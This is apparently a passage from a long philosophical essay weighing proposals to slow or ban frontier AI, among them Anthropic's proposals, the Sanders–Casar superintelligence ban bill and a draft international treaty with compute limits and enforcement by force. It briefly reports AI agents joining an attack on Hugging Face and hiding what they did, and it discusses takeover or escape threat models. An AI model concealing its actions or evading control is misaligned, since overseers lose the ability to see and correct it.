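Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks Amodei is sincere but should not be the one to set the pace. He objects that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them whenever they get in its way. He also notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's flotation.

Karpf's most specific criticism concerns the embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that the government requires banks to accept those supervisors. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator who sits beside its employees, does similar work and earns a fifth as much will eventually apply for a job there. Karpf expects the relationship to resemble the one between the energy company Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen.

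This is a good objection to the Accord and to voluntary evaluation, but it supports the move to legislation. Congress could make every frontier developer pay into a fund, have a public agency hire the evaluators at competitive salaries, and bar them for two years from joining a company they had inspected. Amodei's November outline addresses part of the objection by proposing that the law require evaluators. It can't address the other part, that a regulated company should not design its own regulation. Congress could follow Cambridge's example from 1976, when scientists gave evidence to the review board but did not sit on it.

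A related charge is that the leading companies want rules in order to keep smaller competitors out. The Next Web rightly calls this a charge, not a proven motive. A rule may also be a good idea even if a company supports it partly out of self-interest, just as hygiene inspections may be a good idea even if a restaurant with a clean kitchen supports them partly because they will embarrass a competitor. The rule should be judged by its effect on competitors who are no more dangerous than the company that asked for it.

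Whether these proposals would hurt competitors depends on the details. If audits cost $10 million a year, a company worth hundreds of billions will barely notice, while a start-up with $20 million in the bank could not survive them. Alaga and Schuett would avoid most of this problem by covering only frontier models, which exempts the vast majority of models. A waiting period could even help competitors if it applied only to models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's own wait does, because it would slow the leader and leave the companies behind it free to catch up.

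C has the strongest complaint, because it is large enough for the rules to cover it but has not caught up. A law that limited each company to its present share of the world's computing power would keep C in third place however careful it was. Under a law that set the same safety test for every company, C could overtake A by passing first.

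## The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Amodei wants Congress to slow frontier AI down but rejects a complete stop. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, want to go much further. On 23 September 2026 they introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would ban everyone in the United States from building superintelligence, including developers who never asked for a rule. Of the cases so far, it is closest to the ban that the supporter on LessWrong compared to holding a surgeon at gunpoint.

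### What the bill would do

The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause other advanced AI. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), a system counts as superintelligence if it beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. An official summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, had used a wider definition, under which a system only had to "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. The difference matters because AI that matches people at a broad range of tasks arguably exists already.

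The bill also bans any system that has any of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) gives the first as the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

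The pause would start immediately and cover systems trained with 10^25 or more calculations. The European Union's AI Act uses the same figure to presume that a model poses systemic risks. Leading companies had passed that threshold by 2023, so the pause would stop work on every new frontier model. It would not cover many specialised systems, such as the protein-folding program AlphaFold 2, which needed far less computation to train. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs.

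The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit their plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public.

Because the pause ends this way, a president who disliked AI, or just the department, could prolong it by leaving posts in the department empty. The Cambridge council, by contrast, had to vote for each extension.

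People who broke the rules or tried to get around them could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face dissolution, which Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty". They say the prison terms are similar to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Their summary lists no exemptions, so a laboratory that wanted superintelligence only for cancer research apparently could not apply for permission.

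The bill has not become law. Fortune's *'It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. It will lapse when that Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Casar has since called for a "skinny bill" in the next Congress that would deal only with recursive self-improvement, and he thinks some Republicans might support it.

Several employees of AI companies have endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly and that people "shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, who writes software at Google DeepMind, thinks the current path will most likely end in an existential catastrophe. Their warnings carry some weight because the bill would stop much of what their employers do. But Scholz said he was not speaking for Google DeepMind,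 and an employee's endorsement does not mean that the company consents. Some people who worry about superintelligence hesitate to support a ban. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking the risk seriously but wants "a more measured approach".

### Would it ban today's AI?

Reason objects that the bill would outlaw systems people already use. In their press release, Sanders and Casar said that today's models can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. Both abilities are on the bill's list of precursor characteristics. METR attributed most of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's progress to the use of AI in research. It is debatable whether that counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but automating research is on the list however much time it saves.

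If Reason is right, the bill would take away help people already receive as well as prevent future help. A clinic could lose a system it uses every day, as Anthropic's customers did in June, and this time no competitor could legally offer an equally capable replacement. The bill also forbids people to possess a banned system. Many people keep copies of open-weight models (those whose weights anyone may download) on their own computers. By McMahan's tests, a state that made people delete these copies would be doing harm, even if the developer had asked for the deletion.

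Reason also objects that the bill bans systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. This objection is weaker, because a city can forbid people to keep dynamite in a flat before any of it has exploded.

The vagueness of the list is a more serious problem, especially as the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. People are reckless, roughly, when they knowingly take a serious risk. An engineer might train a model to fix software bugs, knowing that AI researchers will use it, and then find that it makes them 30% faster. She couldn't tell from the words "greatly accelerate" whether she could go to prison. Congress could reduce this problem by tying each trait to a published test. It could also give people who rely on existing systems time to replace them.

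### The hungry man and the market

In *Is There a Right to Immigrate?* (2010), the philosopher Michael Huemer imagines a starving man, Marvin, who sets out to buy bread at a market where people are willing to trade with him. Another man, Sam, blocks his way by force, and Marvin goes home and dies. Huemer thinks Sam has harmed Marvin and violated his rights. If Sam had only refused to share his own bread, he would have failed to help, which might also be wrong but would be easier to justify.

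Huemer uses the case to argue against immigration restrictions, which keep people from employers and landlords who would gladly deal with them. He relies on a presumption against coercion, which holds that harming people by force or threats is wrong without a special reason. Many ordinary reasons are not good enough. For example, Sam can't excuse himself by saying that his daughter also shops at the market and that Marvin's shopping there would raise the price of her bread.

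Under the bill, Congress would be in Sam's position, with developers as the bakers and patients among the customers. It would threaten developers with prison to stop an exchange that both sides want. On Huemer's view, Congress must therefore give a special reason for the ban, but a company that decides not to build needs no such reason because, like a baker who stays at home, it isn't blocking anyone's way.

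The presumption also makes some reasons for a ban look weak. If Congress banned advanced AI only to protect accountants' wages, it would be reasoning as Sam did about his daughter's bread. Many people think a state may protect workers from competition, but it would be hard to offer this as a reason to someone dying for lack of a cure.

Marvin's case differs from the patients' in one way that favors the bill. Marvin will certainly starve without the bread, which is already on the stalls. The patients lose only a chance of rescue, as with experimental drugs, because nobody has built a superintelligence or knows which diseases it would cure.

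Danger to bystanders weakens the parallel much more. Suppose the bakers are about to light a new kind of oven that might burn down the town, and Sam stops them. Marvin still starves, but Sam has the kind of reason Huemer's presumption allows for, since people may use force to protect others from serious harm. And if the bakers have no right to risk other people's lives this way, Marvin has no claim to bread from that oven.

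The oven parallel fits worst for a system that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, because such a system would be extremely dangerous, and best for a model that has checked a clinic's prescriptions for months without hurting anyone and would become illegal because it can also speed up AI research. A supporter of the bill could still answer that the clinic's model is dangerous if other people use it, but that is a better reason to control who uses the model and for what than to take it away from the clinic.

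People also disagree about how dangerous the oven is, and a presumption decides what happens when neither side can prove its case. Huemer's presumption favours the bakers, but there is also a presumption against exposing other people to serious danger, which favours the town. With an ordinary oven, Sam should have to show that it is unsafe, because bakers have used ovens for thousands of years. If the oven is unlike any before it and its builders admit that they may lose control of the fire, it seems fairer for them to have to show that it is safe.

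Sanders makes roughly this argument. He told reporters that it would be irresponsible to let companies make their products even more advanced when their leaders acknowledge that they are losing control. When he first announced the bill, he also cited the attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents took part in that attack and tried to hide what they were doing. The attack is good evidence that companies can lose control of AI agents, but much weaker evidence that a superintelligence would kill everyone.

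Ignorance about the danger supports the bill's pause better than its permanent ban. A pause gives the new department time to investigate, as the Cambridge moratorium gave the review board time to question experts. A permanent ban seems to assume that no precaution will ever make superintelligence safe enough, and nobody knows whether that is true. Supporters could reply that a later Congress could repeal the ban if researchers learned how to build superintelligence safely. That is a reasonable reply, but repeal could take years after the evidence had changed, and patients would be dying in the meantime.

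### Does Congress have more authority than Sam?

Most people think that a legislature may do things that Sam, a private individual, may not. Philosophers disagree about whether this is true and, if so, why.

Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that authorities exist to help people act on reasons they already have. He thought one person normally has authority over another if the other would follow his own reasons better by obeying than by deciding for himself. For example, two people in a dispute may do best to accept an arbitrator's ruling, even if each thinks it slightly wrong. The arbitrator is supposed to base the ruling on the reasons that already applied to them, and the ruling replaces their own judgement about what to do.

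Developers already have a reason not to endanger the public. But each may keep racing because the others are racing, as companies A and B did in the prisoner's dilemma. A law that stops everyone could help them act on that reason. Raz's argument also applies to company C, which thinks the danger is exaggerated. If C is wrong, it has the same reason to stop as the others, whether or not it realises this.

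Raz's view also limits authority, because a government may have authority over one person but not another. He suggested that an expert pharmacologist might not be subject to the government's authority on the safety of drugs. An AI researcher could make the same argument about Congress's authority over AI, since few of its members could explain how a company trains a model. But knowing how her own model works doesn't enable her to stop her competitors, and she may misjudge a risk that she is paid to take. Her expertise counts for more on technical details. If she knows that 10^25 calculations is a bad measure of danger, her main reason to respect that threshold is that everyone needs to follow the same rule.

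It is harder to show that a ban helps a dying patient act on her own reasons, because she has a strong reason to try to survive and the ban hinders her. Raz could answer that she also has a moral reason not to be saved at grave risk to everyone else. She does if the risk is grave, but then the danger justifies the ban to her, and the authority of Congress adds little to that justification.

Thomas Christiano, in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), starts instead with citizens who have to live under common rules but disagree about what those rules should be. They also tend to favour their own interests and misunderstand other people's. Christiano argues that a society can publicly treat its members as equals only by giving each an equal say. In his view, someone who defies a democratic law because she disagrees with it puts her own judgement above everyone else's, so she has a duty to obey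 even if the law is mistaken.

Christiano's argument fits superintelligence well. A company that builds it acts on its own estimate of the risk, but the result affects everyone. The company might be right, but so might the people who disagree, and they had no say in the decision. Christiano thinks a democracy would lose its authority if it took away some citizens' votes or basic liberties. A rule against training enormous models doesn't seem to take away either, though a rule against publishing or discussing the mathematics might.

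Huemer denies that states have any special authority. In *The Problem of Political Authority* (2013), he describes an evening out when your companions vote to make you pay for everyone's drinks. The vote doesn't oblige you to pay, and they have no right to lock you up if you refuse. He thinks the same is true of larger votes, and that a state may use force only where a private person would be justified in using it.

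That would not necessarily rule out the whole bill. Huemer also thinks a passenger in a sinking lifeboat may force the others to bail if nothing else will save them. If someone were about to switch on a system that would probably kill everyone, a neighbour would be justified in breaking down the door to stop them, and by the same reasoning so would the state. But the neighbour would not be justified in making every AI company in the country apply to him for a charter, or in imprisoning someone for 20 years for recklessly keeping a copy of a banned model. Huemer's view therefore allows the state to stop the most dangerous projects but makes much of the proposed department hard to defend.

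### A people's decision not to build

Supporters of a ban could try to avoid the comparison with Sam by describing the ban as collective self-restraint. When a company's directors vote five to four against building a system, the company has decided not to build it. Nobody says that the five directors coerced the other four, and patients can complain at most that the company failed to help them. Perhaps a democratic ban is the same kind of decision on a larger scale, in which the American people decline to build superintelligence through their shared decision-making procedure. On this view, the ban is much closer to a firm's refusal than to a gunman's threat. Sanders comes close to this idea when he says that "a handful of Big Tech CEOs" should not write their own rules.

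The directors, however, are deciding what to do with the company's own computers. The four who lose the vote can resign, raise money and build the system somewhere else. A developer who opposed the ban could not build it even with her own money and machines, and leaving the country is much harder than leaving a job. Similarly, if the 60% of a town's residents who give up meat also close the butcher's shop, they are restraining the other 40% as well as themselves.

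The argument works better for public projects. If voters decided that their government should neither build superintelligence nor pay for it, they would be withholding their own help, like McMahan's donor. To cover private projects, the argument needs something like Hall's view that political society can decide who has a right to resources. Hall's view is partly right, because AI companies depend on public research and on power grids that everybody pays for. But a state that paid for an engineer's education doesn't own everything she builds.

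Dying patients are an even harder test than developers, because they may lose their lives if they lose the vote, not just money and the freedom to do certain work. It would be strange to tell a patient who voted against the ban that she is part of a people that has declined the cure. About three million people die in the United States each year, so if a ban delayed cures by five years, at most about 15 million Americans would die who might otherwise have lived. That is less than 5% of the population, so they could all vote against the ban and still lose easily.

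Christiano worries about minorities that lose every vote. The dying don't quite fit this description, because almost everyone expects to be old or ill one day and so has some reason to protect people who are. But a woman with two years to live doesn't have time to wait until she is in the majority.

Most children have more to gain from a delay than old people do. A healthy American ten-year-old has well under a 1% chance of dying in the next ten years, while an 80-year-old's chance is over 50%. If a ten-year delay lowered the chance of a catastrophe by two percentage points, it would probably be good for the child and might be terrible for the 80-year-old. A vote is one way to settle that conflict, but it excludes children, whose interests most favour waiting.

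A child with leukaemia is in a different position, because a delay could kill her too. It would be absurd to tell her that she had restrained herself. But the companies didn't ask her before putting her at risk either, and adults have to choose for her even if Congress doesn't pass the bill. If they choose a ban, the best reason they can give her is the danger to other people, including other children.

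A democratic ban is therefore partly self-restraint and partly coercion. Its supporters give up something themselves, which is more than Sam does when he stops Marvin. Their decision is fairer because they share the burden they impose. But they also take the same thing from people who didn't agree to give it up, some of whom may lose far more.

All this assumes that the American people want the ban, which is unclear. Fortune mentions a 2026 poll that found Americans had grown more concerned over the past year about AI's impact on the environment. But someone can worry about how much electricity data centres use without wanting to ban superintelligence.

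People who want AI to slow down may not support this bill either. Someone who thinks AI is developing too fast might want a permanent ban, or might be satisfied with Anthropic's 14-day wait or the audits in the White House Accord. Someone who fears for human survival might still want the United States to build superintelligence before China does. To find out whether people support this bill, a pollster would have to mention the prison terms, the possible loss of systems they already use and the possible delay to new treatments.

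Axios suggested that Sanders believes there is an audience for much more aggressive policy, and he may be right. Even 70% support in a poll would not replace a vote, because opponents can argue against a bill in Congress, members can amend it, and voters can remove the people who passed it. Until Congress votes, nobody can defend the ban as a decision the people have made.

### What a vote would change

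If Congress passed the bill, legitimacy might change what kind of act the ban is, lower the burden of justifying it, or settle only who has the right to decide.

It is hard to see how a vote could change whether a ban prevents a rescue or withholds help. Suppose two countries have identical bans, one passed by an elected parliament and the other imposed by a general after a coup. In both, officials stop a company that is ready to supply a cure, and the same number of patients die. If the general has prevented a rescue, so has the parliament. Property rights could make a difference, since a state that owns the laboratory is withholding its own help, but the state might own the laboratory under either government.

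In *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?* (2005), Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule argue that the distinction between doing and allowing harm doesn't apply to governments, because a government that leaves something legal has also chosen a policy. If they are right, Congress would be as responsible for deaths caused by AI it could have banned as for deaths caused by a ban.

Legitimacy more plausibly lowers the burden of justification. Suppose experts put the chance that a new system will cause mass deaths at anywhere from 0.1% to 5%. A private group that destroyed a data centre to stop the system would be acting on its own guess, and another group might be just as sure that it ought to defend the building. Congress can hear both sides and make one rule for everybody, so it seems fair to let it act on evidence that would not justify sabotage.

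But the burden doesn't fall equally on everyone. Developers and healthy voters can reasonably put up with some mistakes because they can campaign for repeal. A patient who will die before the next election gets much less from that opportunity. A legislature that threatens violators with 20 years in prison also needs better evidence and a much clearer rule than Cambridge, which threatened them with a fine of $200 a day.

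Legitimacy may settle who has the right to decide, which is the most modest effect it could have and the one with the strongest case. A judge has the right to decide a case even if she decides it badly, and the losing side should normally obey and appeal. Similarly, a developer who thought the ban foolish would have a duty to stop building but could try to get the law changed. Christiano's argument supports this directly, while Huemer would reject it. The gunman in the surgeon's case has no right to decide whether the operation goes ahead, even if he is correct about its dangers. Congress could have the right to decide about AI and still be wrong, in which case it would have wronged the patients.

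Congress would therefore still need to give patients and developers a good reason for each part of the bill. If a system is defined as one that could destroy humanity, that danger is most of the reason to ban it, though Congress would need evidence that a particular system met the definition. The precursor list is much harder to justify, because it may cover models that millions of people use, most of them without harm. Casar's narrower bill might avoid this problem. It could leave today's models in use and only forbid companies from letting them build their successors without human involvement, which Amodei also wants the law to prevent.

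## Bans that reach other countries' developers

If Congress passed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a company in Shenzhen or Abu Dhabi could still build what the Act forbids. To stop that company, a ban would have to reach people in other countries who never voted for the legislators who wrote it. In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, published a draft treaty meant to do this, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

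### The draft treaty

Members would stop making general-purpose AI more capable until they knew how to build superintelligence safely, which might take decades. The limits depend on how many calculations a developer uses in training.

| Calculations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run on site |
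| More than 10^24 | Forbidden |
| More than 10^23, to train an existing model further | Forbidden |

The 10^24 limit is a tenth of the figure in the Sanders–Casar bill. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many calculations as the limit allows. People could keep using existing models, and the treaty's technical body could make exceptions for medicine, self-driving cars and safety tests.

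To enforce the limits, members would move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) into monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 calculations and two years to perform 10^24.

Better training methods would undermine these limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 calculations today would take 10^22 in about four years. Peter Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, mentions estimates as high as 60-fold, which would shorten the four years to just over one. So the draft also forbids research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and restricts work on better AI chips. It encourages research on particular uses, such as drug discovery.

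The treaty's members would check on each other with cameras in data centres, their own spies and satellites, interviews with AI researchers and protection for whistleblowers. A country would have 24 hours to open a suspicious site if the Executive Council demanded it. At first the Council would consist of the United States and China.

Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to countries that stayed out of the treaty. They would also need permission to sell those countries other advanced chips, including the processors in phones. If a country seemed to be working on superintelligence and sanctions did not stop it, a member could sabotage or bomb its data centres. A country could leave the treaty with a year's notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large clusters, and other countries could still attack it if it started building superintelligence.

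Scher and colleagues argue that only global enforcement would work. They think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if the United States and China paused together, somebody else would probably catch up after a couple of years. They believe a superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone, and that even a 10% chance of this is unacceptable. They admit that the treaty would mean forgoing beneficial AI, though they don't estimate how much, and argue that racing to superintelligence would be worse.

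The draft treaty lets people run existing models because in 2025 these did not seem able to speed up AI research much. At Anthropic, models now speed it up substantially. According to the draft's commentary, models with this ability would require controls on running AI as well as training it. A treaty written today might therefore have to restrict systems that foreign hospitals already use.

### Four ways to stop a foreign developer

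Suppose a Brazilian laboratory wants 10,000 chips to train a model that designs drugs, and Brazil has not joined the treaty.

A chipmaker that refuses to sell to the laboratory is only withholding help, like McMahan's donor, because the chips belong to the chipmaker. A government that won't rent out time on its own supercomputer is in much the same position. Either might owe the laboratory more if the laboratory had already paid.

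A laboratory gets no chips whether the chipmaker refuses to sell or its government forbids the sale, but in the second case the government has blocked a willing supplier. This resembles a version of Huemer's story about the market in which Sam leaves Marvin alone and locks the bakers in their houses. Sam would be coercing the bakers and not Marvin, but Marvin would still starve. An embargo likewise coerces the chipmaker, and on Barry and Øverland's view it enables harm to any patients the laboratory would have saved.

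How much harm an embargo does depends on who else is selling. If Sam locks in one baker out of 50, Marvin can buy bread from another. But Scher and colleagues report that Taiwan's TSMC has about 90% of the market for the most advanced processors, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed to produce them. An embargo that covered both companies would be like locking in nearly every baker, because buyers would have almost no other source of these processors.

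Suppose the laboratory already has its chips, and a foreign government threatens to freeze its bank accounts unless it stops. This threat acts on the developer directly, because the government would be penalising the laboratory for what it does with its own equipment. The laboratory isn't asking that government or its companies for anything. Some sanctions are closer to withholding help. For example, refusing visas to the laboratory's staff keeps them out of the government's own territory, whereas freezing their savings takes control of their property. Sanctions on the whole of Brazil would also hurt people who had nothing to do with the laboratory.

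Bombing the laboratory would destroy its property and might kill staff, which is doing harm on any ordinary view. If the laboratory's system were already treating patients, the attacker would also be removing protection that someone else had provided, and could not excuse itself by saying that it did not cause the patients' diseases. *Doing and Allowing Harm to Refugees* (Hillier-Smith, 2020) makes a similar point about rich countries, which philosophers usually treat as bystanders to the refugee crisis. A state that forces refugees into dangerous detention centres harms them even if it did not create the danger there, just as someone who pushes a man in front of a train harms him even if they did not start the train.

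Force needs the strongest justification of the four, but it won't always do the most damage. A 20-year embargo on a large country might kill many more people than a cyberattack that wrecked one data centre and injured nobody.

### Must a ban be justified to foreigners?

Political philosophers have had a similar argument about immigration. Abizadeh (2008), in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, starts from the democratic principle that a state must justify its coercion to everyone it coerces. By this he means that they must have a chance to help make the rules, not only that there are good reasons for the rules. Border controls use fences, police and prison against foreigners as well as citizens, so he concludes that foreigners are entitled to a say in those controls.

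Abizadeh counts people as subject to coercion even if they never try to do what the law forbids. A law against murder threatens people who have no wish to kill anyone, and American border law threatens a Zambian who has never thought of moving to America. In his view, such threats always compromise a person's independence, because they subject one person to another's will.

David Miller replied in *Why Immigration Controls Are Not Coercive* (2010) that preventing someone from doing something is different from coercing him. As Mendoza explains the idea in *Crimmigration and the Ethics of Migration* (2020), a border guard stops a migrant from entering one particular country but leaves her other options open. Miller accepts that this may restrict her freedom, but denies that it entitles her to a vote. According to Abizadeh's *Democratic Legitimacy and State Coercion* (2010), Miller makes an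 exception for controls that leave someone without an adequate range of valuable options.

In one of Miller's examples, Jane tells Peter that she won't go with him if he chooses a certain Thai restaurant. She has ruled out one option without coercing him. Abizadeh replies that if Jane threatens to kill or imprison Peter for going there, she is coercing him, however many other restaurants there are. He adds that laws against murder also rule out just one course of action, so by Miller's argument most of the criminal law would need no democratic justification.

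Abizadeh's argument is the stronger one in this exchange, but his principle gives foreigners little say over a chip embargo. An embargo threatens the chipmaker, who can vote, and need not threaten the Brazilian laboratory. It affects the laboratory and its patients, but Abizadeh bases his argument on who is coerced, not on who is affected. The laboratory would be entitled to a say if the law also threatened foreign smugglers with prison. To give the patients a say, he would need the broader principle that everyone affected by a decision should take part in it, which he neither uses nor rejects.

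On Miller's view, an embargo looks even easier to defend, because the laboratory could still use existing models or, under the draft, rent monitored chips over the internet. However, his exception might apply to the rule on other advanced chips. A country would still have plenty of options if it couldn't train a giant model, but it might not if it couldn't buy phones or hospital computers.

The two views differ much more about a worldwide ban backed by force. For Abizadeh, the ban threatens everybody on earth, so everybody is owed a say, and a council of two governments falls far short of that. Miller could answer that the ban prevents one specific thing, training above 10^24 calculations, and leaves the laboratory free to do almost any other research. This answer is hard to accept when the ban is enforced by an air strike, because the government threatening the strike is much more like the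 Jane who kills than the Jane who stays at home.

Miller's own reasons for defending borders also count against such a ban. In *Controlling Immigration in the Name of Self-Determination*, Miller argues that a people has an interest in deciding its own future, and that the group that makes a decision should also live with the results. This supports a country's right to decide what its own companies sell, but it hardly supports the right of the American and Chinese governments to decide what happens in a laboratory in São Paulo. Brazil can't simply appeal to self-determination either, because if the laboratory's work endangers the whole world, everyone else has to live with the results of Brazil's decision.

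*Democratic Legitimacy and Coercively Enforced Borders* takes a position between these two, arguing that a state owes democratic justification only to people it coerces involuntarily and indefinitely. A six-month emergency ban might not need this justification, but the draft treaty would, since it has no end date and leaving it does not remove the threat of force.

*Dangerous Daydreams* (Blog of the APA, 2024) criticises philosophers who defend border controls, including Miller, for ignoring how states enforce them against people who resist. Scher and his colleagues deserve credit for being open about enforcement. In their draft, they tell members to minimise harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", and so admit that some civilians may die.

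### Consent by treaty

No world parliament exists to put Abizadeh's answer into practice. He suggests more modest arrangements, such as joint institutions between countries or a role for foreigners in a country's decisions, but a ban may be needed before they exist. The usual substitute is a treaty, in which governments agree on behalf of their people.

If Brazil's elected government signed the treaty, the laboratory would be in roughly the position of an American developer under an act of Congress, because its owners had a vote, even if they voted for the other side. When a dictator signs, other countries can point to his signature if he later complains of interference, and they have enough grounds to stop him from building superintelligence himself. But his signature doesn't show that his subjects agreed. China, one of the two countries that would run the treaty, has about 1.4 billion people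 who can't vote out their government.

Rejecting a dictator's signature on a treaty altogether would be a mistake. If democracies could make treaties only with each other, they could not have agreed with the Soviet Union to limit nuclear weapons. A dictator's consent can make a treaty possible, and it makes war less likely. But the people he rules are still owed a reason for the ban that doesn't depend on his consent, and the danger to their own lives could be that reason.

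Pressure to join also weakens consent. Scher and colleagues expect most countries to join willingly once they understand the risk, but they would also induce countries to join by offering access to AI infrastructure, and allow economic sanctions against those that hold out. A government that signs to keep its supply of chips does not consent very freely. Under the draft, members must also accept changes they have not seen, because the Council can amend the treaty without the other members' approval. A country might reasonably accept a limit of 10^24 but object when the Council lowers it to 10^22.

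### Defence against a danger that crosses borders

Suppose a landowner is building a dam that engineers expect to burst and drown a village across the border. The villagers may stop him even though he has never had a vote in their country, because he has no right to flood them. The draft relies on this idea when it cites the right of self-defence in the United Nations Charter. If a foreign laboratory really is about to build something that will probably kill everyone, its lack of a vote in the country trying to stop it is a weak objection.

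But this argument applies only to real dangers, and the draft's limits cover much more. The draft presumes that anyone who trains an AI system beyond the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. If the Brazilian laboratory used 2 × 10^24 calculations to train its drug-design model without permission, the treaty would treat this as a threat to humanity. Yet members could keep running DeepSeek-R1, which took twice as many calculations to train.

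Scher and colleagues set the limit so low because nobody can predict exactly when a model becomes dangerous, and because a given amount of computation produces a more capable model as methods improve. That is a good reason for countries to accept a wide safety margin for themselves, but a much weaker reason to bomb people who never accepted it. A village may forbid its residents to build dams over two metres high, but that doesn't entitle it to blow up a three-metre dam abroad without evidence that the dam is unsafe.

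A state can't justify a strike by counting expected deaths alone. A project with a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people would kill 8,000 on average, so a strike that killed 20 technicians would seem worthwhile. By that reasoning a state could bomb almost any large data centre whose safety it couldn't prove. A defensible rule has to require good evidence that the danger is substantial, as well as enormous stakes. It also has to account for the risk of retaliation, which could be the greatest danger of all if the other country has nuclear weapons.

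Someone also has to judge the evidence. The draft sensibly rules out annexation and regime change, and requires a member that uses force to explain its purpose publicly and stop once the threat is over. But the Council would review the attack only afterwards, and both members must agree to its decisions. If the United States bombed the Brazilian laboratory by mistake, the Council apparently could not condemn the attack unless the United States agreed. An independent panel that included countries outside the Council would be a better judge, and except in an emergency it could review the evidence before an attack.

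### Countries that did not write the rules

The richest and most powerful countries built today's AI, and under the draft two of them would decide how much AI is enough for everyone else. Poorer countries have particular reason to object. A country with few doctors might gain more from better medical AI than one where most people can already see a specialist, and it would lose those gains under rules it had no part in making.

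This complaint is somewhat weaker against the draft, which lets members keep using existing models and adapt them within limits. Its suggested path to a treaty also includes pooled resources, so that countries could benefit from AI without programmes of their own. The United States and China would give up more than anyone else, since they have the laboratories that would have to stop. In this respect the draft is fairer than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let five countries keep their nuclear weapons while others promised not to build any.

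One reply to the complaint is that poorer countries bear the risk too. A superintelligence that escaped from a laboratory in California would kill people in Malawi as surely as people in California, and nobody asked Malawians whether the laboratory should build it. Without a ban, a few companies make that decision for them, which is hardly more democratic than leaving it to a council of two governments.

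This is a strong reply to the view that leaving the companies alone respects poorer countries' wishes. But if Malawians share the risk, that is a reason to give Malawi a say on the Council. Its people might also weigh the risk differently. They have more to gain from better medicine soon, but they are much younger on average than Americans, so they have more years to lose in a catastrophe. Outsiders can't tell which matters more to Malawians without asking them.

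Many people in poor countries die of diseases that doctors elsewhere already know how to prevent or cure. Rich members that wanted a ban could also pay for more of this care, which might save some of the people who would otherwise die because of the delay. That wouldn't help a patient whose disease only a future AI could cure, but it would show that the ban's supporters took the losses seriously.

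### Would governments agree out of self-interest?

A treaty would need much less coercion if governments saw it as in their own interest. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) disputes the usual objection that governments, like companies A and B, are in a prisoner's dilemma. In its model, two states can each race or pause, and racing carries a 15% risk of a catastrophe that harms both states, whoever causes it.

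In a simplified version of the argument, two states are equally matched. Each values getting superintelligence safely at 1, its rival getting it safely at 0, and a catastrophe at −*C*. A state that races always beats one that pauses, and if both do the same thing, each has an even chance of winning. The table shows what one state can expect.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It pauses | 0.5 | −0.15*C* |
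| It races | 0.85 − 0.15*C* | 0.425 − 0.15*C* |

If the rival pauses, pausing is better if *C* is above about 2.3, meaning a catastrophe is more than about 2.3 times as bad as winning is good. If the rival races, racing is better whatever *C* is, because a state that pauses loses and still faces the same danger. So when *C* is above that level, both states pausing is stable, but so is both racing. Inspectors would then matter more than penalties, as with two companies that both fear a catastrophe.

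Roussel and colleagues call this situation Trust, and find three others in their fuller model. In Preemption, both states race because each fears losing more than it fears catastrophe. In Safe Harmony, the danger looks so great that both pause. In Subversion, the leader pauses but the trailing state races because it sees a chance to overtake. A pause becomes more likely when the winner's advantage is smaller, and when there is some uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible.

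The results depend heavily on what leaders believe. If they thought racing carried a 1% risk instead of 15%, *C* in the simplified version would have to be above 49 before either had reason to pause. Roussel and colleagues concede there seems to be little room for a moratorium at present, but think growing fear of AI is creating more. They cite a poll in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The poll is some evidence of the pressure American politicians will face from voters, but it is little evidence of what leaders in Beijing believe.

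Barnett thinks diplomacy, economic pressure or the threat of force might be enough to manage a few countries that refused to cooperate, but that a ban could become impossible to enforce once enough chips had spread to places nobody was tracking. An early agreement could therefore need less force than one delayed until attitudes change.

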